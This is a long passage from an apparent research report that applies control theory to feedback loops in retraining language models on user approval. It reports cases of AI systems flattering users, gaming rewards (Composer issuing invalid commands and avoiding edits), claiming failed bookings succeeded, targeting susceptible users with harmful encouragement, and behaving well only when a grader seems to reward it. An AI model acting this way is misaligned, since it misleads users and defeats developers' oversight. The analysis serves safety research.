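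## What has happened in products trained on their users' feedback?

The conditions in earlier sections depend on how strongly users respond to each new model. Companies that retrain on live feedback can measure this but publish little of what they find. Their accounts still give some evidence on whether a feedback loop that went wrong was unstable or was settling at a bad end point. To tell these apart, we need the same measurement on several versions. Changes that grow from one version to the next suggest instability, while changes that shrink suggest the loop is settling, whether or not the end point is good.

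### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

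OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The new version did well in standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that trial users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something seemed wrong with the model, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The company had no release test for sycophancy,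 although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of votes as the new reward. A model trained to win votes will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Control engineers call part of a system's state unobservable if the available measurements can't reveal it, and flattery was close to unobservable here. A stability monitor would have needed a signal that doesn't depend on users' approval. Developers could, for example, give every version the same prompts, in which users state false beliefs, and record how often each version agrees.

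A single round can't show whether the loop gain was above 1. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Two flattering versions in a row could mean that the error was growing or that the model was approaching a flattering equilibrium. OpenAI describes the vote-based reward as new in April, so something else probably contributed to the flattery in March. OpenAI's explanation, that the balance between rewards changed, fits a flattering equilibrium better than instability because it doesn't require errors to build up over repeated rounds.

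A slower feedback loop ran through OpenAI's decisions. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users' reactions to a less flattering model can therefore push the developer back towards flattery, and an analysis of the training process alone would miss this effect.

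### How the weight on approval tips the balance

A small change in the weights on different rewards can change behaviour a lot, even when training is stable. Suppose a frank answer gets 1 point more than a flattering one from the main reward, but 2 points less from users' votes. The votes have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the log-odds of the flattering answer after training are (3w − 1)/β. With β = 0.2, raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the share of flattering answers from 12% to 73%, although training converges at both weights.

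Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, varied such a weight in Meta AI, a live chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which answers users would give a "Love" reaction, a heart that about 0.1% of messages receive. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the weight on this reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

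| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the conversation wasn't ending. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data.

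Whether this loop is stable depends on what users do next. If they rarely give hearts to unprompted goodbyes, the next reward model will learn from fresh data to score them lower, but if they keep giving them hearts, goodbyes may become still more common. The Meta researchers reported only one round, which shows how the weight affects the model but not how the changed conversations would affect a later reward model. Measuring that second effect could take a lot of data, since even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%.

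*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, for a given prompt, training against a fixed reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief exactly when the reference policy's agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than its other answers. Comparing average rewards is enough only when β is large.

For example, suppose half of the reference policy's answers correct the user, and each of these scores 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 3, so they average 0.3. With β = 2, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. With β = 0.5, it raises the share to 85%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few high scores. A developer who compared only average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

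The formula for the change also includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that agree with false beliefs before training. If p is near zero, training therefore increases this agreement very little.

Much of the initial flattery may come from earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each major training stage of three open models. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, each model already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is a reason not to blame user votes for all the flattery in GPT-4o. However, these models learned from prepared datasets, so the study doesn't test the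 effect of repeated training on live votes.

### Code suggestions retrained every two hours

The code editor Cursor retrains its Tab model much more often. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

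In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. By the company's own figures, a Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

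A loop like this can correct unwanted suggestions faster than it restores useful ones. Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability q, and users would accept it with probability p. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of showing it is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). If p is 0.5, a model that shows the suggestion once in 1,000 opportunities improves about 250 times more slowly than one that shows it half the time. Never showing it is an unstable equilibrium, but the model may take so long to move away that the equilibrium looks stable. Cursor has not reported this problem with Tab.

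GitHub uses a slower loop for a similar feature in its coding assistant, Copilot. The reward comes from a large reasoning model that applies written criteria, and live users' clicks help decide whether a new version replaces the old one. An April 2025 release showed 17.9% more suggestions than its predecessor. Developers complained that there were too many, and the May release showed 18.8% fewer. GitHub's engineers made this correction, whereas Cursor's reward makes such adjustments automatically. GitHub then tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer but kept the May version because none was good enough. In November it released a version that showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate.

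### An incentive that never reversed

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline.

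Cursor reports that it improved Composer 1.5 through A/B testing. The agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Discarded examples brought no penalty, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

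The other problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The incentive to avoid risky edits persisted no matter how few edits the model made. Jackson and colleagues say that, left unchecked, editing rates "decrease precipitously". The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

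Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Composer edits code in 80% of cases where it could, and each five-hour round lowers the log-odds of editing by 0.2. The editing rate falls to 60% after five rounds, 35% after ten and 7% after twenty, or about four days. The loop gain in log-odds is 1 because each round lowers the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting policy. The original editing rate was never an equilibrium, and the model approaches one where it never edits. A loop can therefore drift away from acceptable behaviour towards a stable but bad end point. For the loop to have an equilibrium at a useful rate, a repaired reward would need to favour more editing when the rate is too low.

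Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, and that each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. This is more plausible for code than for flattery, because programmers often find out when code fails. Even so, users' reactions alone didn't correct either problem. Cursor's engineers had to change how the company turned those reactions into rewards. They also monitored the editing rate, a signal separate from the reward. OpenAI had no such signal for sycophancy.

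Longer tasks could make this loop harder to stabilise. Users now typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and receive feedback only every few hours or less often. Suppose each round corrects the model by k times its last measured error. With current measurements, the error dies out if k is between 0 and 2. If the measurements are one round old, k must be below 1, and if they are two rounds old, it must be below about 0.62. A value of k that works with current measurements can therefore make the error swing by growing amounts when measurements are late.

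### When a few users reward bad answers

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated repeated training on users' approval. The researchers started with a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, other language models voted thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those votes. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking help, advice about risky choices and political questions.

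When all the simulated users rewarded bad answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy-like setting, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, but responded appropriately to everyone else.

A possible reason that such a small group is enough is that the best RLHF policy for each prompt depends on the reference policy and the reward for that prompt, not on how common the prompt is. Suppose susceptible users score a harmful answer 1 higher than a good one, other users score it 1 lower, β is 0.2, and the reference policy gives both answers equally often. If the policy can tell the groups apart, it gives the harmful answer to susceptible users 99% of the time and to others less than 1% of the time. If it can't, and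 2% of users are susceptible, the harmful answer scores 0.96 lower on average and everyone gets it less than 1% of the time. When the policy can tell the groups apart, the susceptible group's small size may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. Williams and colleagues used a different training method, so this explains their result only by analogy.

Each model was trained until users' approval stopped rising. This is the clearest case so far of a loop settling at a bad end point, although the model's behaviour could still have been changing when approval levelled off. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained models scored no differently from the original model.

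Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when as much as 75% of the training data was safety data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

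Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, so their result depends on how those users voted. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few malicious votes can make a model spread false information to all its users.

### A year of nightly retraining

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a much longer simulation, retraining small language models every night for up to a year. Most of the 127 runs used a simulated online shop, where the model searched for and bought products that customers requested. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Before training, it scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks.

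The choice of judge had a large effect on the score. In a run that used the true outcomes, the score climbed to 64 within two weeks and never fell below 55 after that. In five runs, the model judged its own attempts after receiving the customer's reaction. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, so a developer who stopped measuring after the first week would have seen only improvement.

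Kongsilp also tried a separate judge, a frozen model that read the customer's reaction. An early version wrongly classified polite remarks, such as "thanks for trying", as approval when they came from customers who had given up. Three of five runs trained on one to three of these misclassified failures on the first night, and their scores collapsed to between 0 and 3. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

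These runs suggest that the loop has more than one region of attraction and that the first night's data determines which one a model enters. Collapse mostly meant that the model stopped buying anything. It then failed almost every time, so it had hardly any successes to learn from. The collapsed state seems to be stable, since the affected runs never recovered.

A more cautious judge accepted only clear verdicts. Four of the five runs that used it scored 53–60 on day 14 but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for runs that used true outcomes. Scarce data may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by training the true-outcome runs on equally few attempts.

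Across 97 of the shop runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model can supply only failures. The comparison between judges is also confounded, because runs without true outcomes also retried failed tasks and trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts.

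In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and they often thanked it sincerely after a failure. The cautious judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed attempts. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, when the model was trained only on true successes. About three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and none came from phone support. The model improved on airline tasks but got much worse at phone support. Accurate feedback therefore didn't keep overall performance stable when the lessons covered the tasks unevenly.

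## Which assumptions fail for large models and human raters?

No product described so far meets all the conditions of any of the convergence theorems, but some conditions have weaker versions that still give a useful result.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| The state is small and measurable | Lyapunov functions checked over a region, most recommender results | A bound on the loop gain |
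| Developers know the target | Designs that steer a system to a set point | A safe set, defined by what the model must not do |
| The loss is strongly convex | The retraining theorem | Curvature in the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters |
| Sensitivity is bounded | The retraining theorem | A bound that holds only near the equilibrium |
| The update rule never changes | Proofs of convergence to one equilibrium | One Lyapunov function that works for every rule in use |
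| Feedback reflects what people want | Any claim that the end point is good | A limit on how wrong the feedback can be |

### State, target and curvature

The solver that checked the levitating ball's Lyapunov function handled a state of only three numbers, while the state of a retraining loop includes billions of parameters and users' unobserved preferences.

Training may move a model in far fewer directions than it has parameters, though. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most important component of the change in a model's weights recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Across eight models and seven training algorithms, this component also changed almost linearly during training, so early checkpoints predict later ones. These results are encouraging for describing the model with a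 small state. But they concern reasoning within single training runs, and a component that explains nearly all the gain in reasoning may explain little of a change in flattery.

Stability analysis often assumes a known target, such as a thermostat's set temperature, but nobody can write down the ideal answer to every prompt. The size of the next retraining step can serve as a Lyapunov function without a target, but it shows only that the loop settles, not that it settles on good answers. Developers can often specify what a model must not do more easily than what it should do, so keeping the model within a safe set is a more practical goal, though it still requires a reliable measure of harm.

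Strong convexity fails for any neural network with interchangeable hidden units. Swapping two of these units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs, so the best fit isn't unique, as it would be under a strongly convex loss. This failure is harmless if we measure the distance between models by their behaviour. But a network can also have several good fits that behave differently on new prompts, and measuring behaviour doesn't remove that problem. The Lyapunov functions for policies avoid this problem only by treating each answer's probability as separately adjustable.

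### Sensitivity and changing rules

The retraining theorem assumes a bound on sensitivity for every pair of models, but a local bound can be enough. Suppose ρ is below 1 whenever we compare the stable model with another model within some distance of it. Each round of retraining then brings any model within that distance closer to the stable one, so later models stay in the region where the bound holds. The developer still has to show that the first model is in that region.

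Differences between users can also smooth out sudden responses. If each user abandons a chatbot once its error rate exceeds a personal limit, and everyone's limit is 10%, a tiny change in the model can drive everyone away. If the limits are spread evenly between 5% and 15%, a change of one percentage point in the error rate drives away at most a tenth of users. This smoothing fails when people react together, for example to a news story. Even a smoothed response can be too sensitive to changes in the model, and then there is probably no efficient general method for finding a stable model.

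Developers also change the update rule itself. Cursor changed Composer's reward to fix both of the problems it found, so the loops before and after each fix were different systems. Control theorists call a system that moves between several rules a switched system, and it can be unstable even if every rule is stable on its own. Take two made-up rules:

- Under rule A, the policy's error becomes twice the old reward model's error, and fresh judgements then remove the reward model's error.
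- Under rule B, the developer restarts the policy, which removes its error, but the new reward model learns from the old policy's answers, and its error becomes twice the old policy's error.

Either rule alone removes all error within two rounds. But if the developer alternates between them, starting with a perfect policy and a reward model with an error of 1, the error grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16.

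The two standard remedies are to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every rule, or to set a minimum dwell time so that each rule has time to reduce the error before the next change. Two rounds would be enough here. Neither remedy covers a rule that the developer hasn't thought of yet, and changing the base model adds a further difficulty because the old and new parameters may not correspond. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training sequences because, they say, researchers lack a principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments.

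### A proof about the wrong quantity

A Lyapunov function built from the reward model's score can improve every round while the answers get worse. Suppose a policy chooses between a plain answer, a good one and a flattering one. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0, 1 and −1. Each round multiplies their probabilities by 1, 2 and 4, then rescales them to sum to 1.

| Round | Plain | Good | Flattering | Average score | V = 2 − average score | True quality |
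|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 16% | 58% | 26% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 7% | 49% | 44% | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2% | 35% | 62% | 1.60 | 0.40 | −0.27 |

V is zero only when every answer is flattering, and it falls each round if the policy gives some flattering answers and some that aren't. V is therefore a valid Lyapunov function, and it proves that the policy converges to the worst answer. True quality rises in the first round, so a short trial would look like a success.

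*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an exact formula for such side effects. Let ω(y) be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of answer y, and let s(y) be any fixed property of the answer, such as its quality or how flattering it is.

1. The new average of s equals the old policy's average of ω · s.
2. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the old policy's average of ω is 1.
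3. The change in the average of s is therefore the average of ω · s minus the average of ω times the average of s, which is the covariance of ω and s.

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait. In the example, ω rises with the score, so the average score must rise. The covariance of ω with quality can be positive or negative, and it changes sign after the first round.

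The formula also shows why an average can't serve as the system's state, because it isn't enough to predict what the next round will do. Two policies may both flatter 10% of the time, but if flattering answers score above average in the first and below average in the second, the next round raises the first policy's flattery rate and lowers the second's.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a half-billion-parameter language model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. This makes sense for a weak model, because copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The formula closely tracked the change,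 but it requires the probabilities after the update, so it can't be used alone to forecast a whole training run.

An accurate reward isn't always enough either. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that chooses between two branches, S and E, and must then reproduce two of three quantities. The agent has only two dimensions to store all three, so some must overlap. Quantities 1 and 2 never occur together on S, so an agent that mostly chooses S does best to store them in the same direction. On E they occur together half the time, and sharing a direction makes them interfere.

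Before errors, branch E yields a return 0.5 higher than S, but the interference lowers E's return by 1. An agent that starts out choosing E 30% of the time therefore learns to avoid it. Its average return rises steadily from −0.15 to 0, even though an agent that specialised in E would average 0.5. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the agent reaches depends on its starting policy.

Shi and colleagues prove that replaying enough data on the better branch removes the trap. For example, if the agent always learned its representation from equal amounts of data on both branches, interference would harm both equally and the agent would learn to choose E. They also found that giving agents broader access to training states improved performance in several simulated environments. The result supports keeping old comparisons in RLHF, although the agents studied received exact rewards rather than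 feedback from human raters.

For human feedback, the weaker assumption is that its error is bounded. If no answer's score differs from its true quality by more than δ, the policy with the highest average score is at most 2δ worse than the best policy. Random mistakes matter less than a bias that all the raters share, which remains however much data the developer collects. If raters accidentally choose the answer they like less in 10% of comparisons, a true lead of 1 looks like a lead of 0.78, but the ranking stays the same.

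### The adaptive control episode

Some earlier proofs in adaptive control were correct but relied on fragile assumptions. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so that it can handle a machine whose behaviour is uncertain or changes. Engineers began developing these controllers in the 1960s for uses such as high-performance aircraft.

In Vernade and colleagues' version, a reference model specifies how the machine should respond, and the controller changes its settings to reduce the tracking error, which is the difference between the actual and desired responses. The Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared difference between the current and ideal settings. Engineers don't need to know the ideal settings, because these cancel out of the update. But they must assume that some settings would make the machine behave exactly like the reference model,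 which is called the "matching assumption".

Around 1980, several groups proved that adaptive controllers of this general kind were stable. Charles Rohrs and colleagues soon showed that a small modeling error could make them unstable. In their example, the designer's model was a simple system with a single lag. The real system had an additional component whose response died away about 15 times faster, so an engineer might reasonably have ignored it.

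The simple model is stable at any positive feedback gain, but adding the fast component makes it unstable when the gain exceeds about 17. A small persistent disturbance left an error that the controller couldn't remove, so the controller kept raising the gain until it passed this limit. A rapidly varying command could also drive the gain past the limit. The stability proofs were correct but didn't apply to the real system.

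Engineers responded with more cautious designs. Projection keeps the settings within a fixed range, a dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise, and leakage pulls the settings back towards a fixed value. Normalisation shrinks the updates when signals are large. Vernade and colleagues note that projection and leakage keep the settings bounded but may leave a permanent error. Robust designs often guarantee only a small error, whereas the original designs guaranteed none.

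A stability proof for RLHF can also fail if its model of the loop omits something small, such as a slow change in users' tastes. One remedy, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, works much like leakage in adaptive control, and it also leaves the policy short of the reward model's optimum.

The comparison fails, however, because developers can't directly measure the error that matters in RLHF, which is the distance from what people want. Adaptive controllers measure their tracking error with instruments. Engineers can also test the same machine repeatedly to limit how much their mathematical model leaves out, but nobody has a comparable limit on how users will respond. Unlike aircraft, models and users may also change their behavior once they learn what is being measured.

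### Models that respond to the grader

Language models may adapt their behaviour to what they believe will be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model can behave identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

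To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In 14 further coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

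This may not happen in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a possible reason. A skill for one task improves only when the model practises that task or a similar one, while reasoning about the grader might help on every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins once the training tasks are varied enough, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as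 well as other skills. The toy model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic.

Reward-seeking undermines the assumption that measuring a system leaves its behaviour unchanged. Suppose a deployed model broke promises at the late o3 version's two rates, and half its tasks looked as if a grader rewarded honesty. It would break promises 48% of the time overall, but only 9% of the time on a test that resembled those tasks. A Lyapunov function based on that test could fall to a low value and stay there. More training on the same test wouldn't help, because the model already behaves well when the developer measures it.

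A model's response to training can also change which correction is best. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an agent that learns fixed actions for some situations and then adjusts its bias, which determines what it does in all other situations. The new bias is a compromise between the old bias and the training.

For example, suppose the right action is always 0, the agent's bias makes it choose 1, and the developer can train it in half of all situations. Suppose also that the agent gives equal weight to its old and new biases. Training it to choose 0 leaves a bias of 0.5 in the other half. Training it to choose −0.2 instead reduces that bias to 0.4 and lowers the average squared error across all situations from 0.125 to 0.10. Gao and Wolitzky find that such overcorrection is often best if the developer knows which biases are possible. Under more pessimistic assumptions,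 it may be best to undercorrect or not train at all.

### Is alignment a feedback control problem?

Some alignment researchers argue that developers should keep correcting a model that continues to learn, instead of trying to give it exactly the right values at the start. Similarly, engineers get a spacecraft to Mars by measuring its course and correcting it along the way, so they don't need a perfect launch angle or a prediction of every disturbance.

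The argument is strong when errors grow gradually. If an error grows by 10% a round, it reaches about 117 times its original size after 50 rounds. If the developer removes 30% of the error before each round's growth, it shrinks by 23% a round instead. It still shrinks if the correction is half as effective, so the developer doesn't need a precise model of the system. Advocates say developers would need tests that detect misalignment, training methods that reliably reduce it, and delays short enough for corrections to work. Developers could shorten the delays by pausing training between rounds.

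Critics reply that the hard part is defining the target and testing how far a model is from it. If developers could measure a model's distance from good values, they could train directly to reduce it. Feedback also doesn't correct a faulty measurement. In the same example, a test that always reads 1 unit too high would leave a permanent error of about 1.4 units in the opposite direction. Some critics are less worried about small errors growing than about a model that has the wrong goals from the start and cooperates only until it is capable enough to stop.

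That worry is part of a broader objection that the changes that matter may be sudden. A model might behave well until it crosses some capability threshold, such as being able to recognise its grader. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports sudden changes in a small system, an agent in a simple grid world that learned in stages, with sharp drops in regret (the gap between its performance and the best possible).

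Some apparent jumps in behaviour are gradual on another scale, such as log-odds. If the log-odds of a behaviour rise by 1 each round, its frequency takes nine rounds to go from 1% to 99%. In the nine rounds before that, it rises from about one in 800,000 to one in 100, and a test of 1,000 answers would probably miss it in most of those rounds.

Control theory can also handle real jumps. Hybrid systems combine gradual and sudden changes, and a Lyapunov function V for such a system may rise at a jump if it falls enough between jumps. If V falls by 20% a round and a jump at most triples it, five rounds between jumps are enough to prevent long-run growth. Developers can also make each update smaller. A commenter on the online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* notes that industrial controllers already limit the size, speed and direction of changes to their settings.

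These methods require a limit on the size of each jump and a measurement that still works after it. Developers might be able to estimate both for a change they have seen before, such as replacing a base model. But they have no data for estimating either when a model gains a capability that no earlier model had, and even a small update might produce such a capability.

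## How can an operator measure and damp the feedback loop?

A developer can measure how the feedback loop responds to small changes in the current model, though nobody can measure how it will respond to a capability that doesn't exist yet. The natural quantity to measure is the loop gain, which also determines how far the developer can safely move the model in response to new feedback.

### Estimating the loop gain

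A developer can deploy two slightly different models to random groups of users, retrain each on its own group's feedback, and divide the difference after retraining by the difference before. In the earlier example with a straight-line reward model, one round turns a slope φ into 1 − φ/β. At β = 0.5, slopes of 1.0 and 1.2 become −1.0 and −1.4, so the ratio is

(−1.4 + 1.0) / (1.2 − 1.0) = −2

The loop gain has a magnitude of 2 and a negative sign, which means that retraining overshoots. The developer should record the sign because some remedies work only for loops that overshoot.

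Suppose each refitted slope has a standard error of 0.05. The developer chose the starting slopes and knows them exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the refits. The difference between the two refitted slopes has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, and dividing by 0.2 gives a standard error of 0.35 for the gain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7, entirely above 1, so the developer can conclude that the loop is unstable. If the starting slopes had differed by only 0.1, the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4, and the developer could not tell whether the loop was stable. Gains close to 1 are much harder to classify, and distinguishing a gain of 1.1 from 1 with the original slopes would take about 48 times as much data.

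Hardt shows how to estimate the gain from two successive rounds of retraining, without splitting users. If the slopes are 0, 1 and −1, the changes are 1 and −2, and their ratio, the estimated gain, is again −2. The same numbers give an equilibrium slope of (1 + 2 × 0)/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The developer could deploy the model with that slope directly, since retraining would never reach it. The estimate is also more precise, with a standard error of 0.07, because the models differ more.

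However, this method fails if something else changes between rounds. Suppose a news story shifts raters' tastes and raises the last slope by 0.3, to −0.7. The estimated ratio becomes −1.7. In the split test, the same shift raises both refitted slopes by 0.3, so their difference still gives a ratio of −2.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) randomises predictions instead of users. The method adds a small amount of random noise to each prediction before publishing it, then checks whether that noise affects the next prediction for the same item. Since the noise is random, any systematic effect must come from feedback. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 100,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.016 for the estimated feedback effect. Halving the noise disturbs users less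 but doubles the standard error.

They added artificial feedback to a search engine's historical data, and their method recovered the feedback's approximate shape. The method keeps the model fixed, so it measures how predictions change the model's inputs but not the effect of retraining.

Errors from one refit also carry over to the next. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) prove that when models are retrained on large samples, their deviations from the ideal path are approximately normal, and the variance accumulates over rounds. At a gain of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05 per refit, the total standard error levels off at 0.058. But the theorem assumes a condition that makes the loop contract, so an operator can't use it to calculate error bars for a test of whether the loop contracts.

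### What a single test can miss

A gain measured between two models may not hold for another pair. In the loop that cubes its error, starting errors of 0.1 and 0.2 give a gain of 0.07, while errors of 1.1 and 1.2 give about 4.

The result also depends on how the two models differ. Suppose retraining halves differences in detail but multiplies differences in flattery by 1.5. Two models that differ by 1 in detail and 0.1 in flattery would show an overall gain of 0.52 in the first round. After ten rounds, the difference between them would be almost six times its original size, nearly all of it in flattery. Keeping the groups separate for several rounds would reveal this growth but also expose users to it.

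A one-round test can miss slow preference drift too. In the earlier loop with memory, which diverges at ε = 0.6, two groups with the same history show a gain of only 0.6 in the first round, then 1.2 in the second. People may take much longer than two rounds to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that borrowers may take years to adapt to a bank's model. They know of no study that has mapped how data respond to a series of real deployments, and they say doing so could be expensive or even unethical. Estimating one gain requires far less data than mapping the whole response, but it can also miss slow reactions.

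The two groups must also have separate training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) shows that a comparison is biased when both models retrain on data from both groups. In the extreme case, both models retrain on the same pooled data and become identical, so the measured gain is zero whatever the true gain is.

*BAFF* (2026) describes a way to measure this bias in a live advertising system. One model first serves all traffic for two days, which clears other models' data from its training set. Two models then generate mixed data for two days. Last, five frozen models each serve a fifth of the traffic for three days. The stages are short to limit business risk, so they would miss most slow changes in users.

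Even with separate datasets, the test can underestimate the gain if users in one group influence users in the other. For example, a loop might have a gain of 2 that comes entirely from users' reactions. If each person responds 70% to their own group's model and 30% to the other's, the difference between the groups' responses is only 40% of what it would be if people responded only to their own group's model. The test then measures a gain of 0.8, although the gain will be 2 once everyone has the same model.

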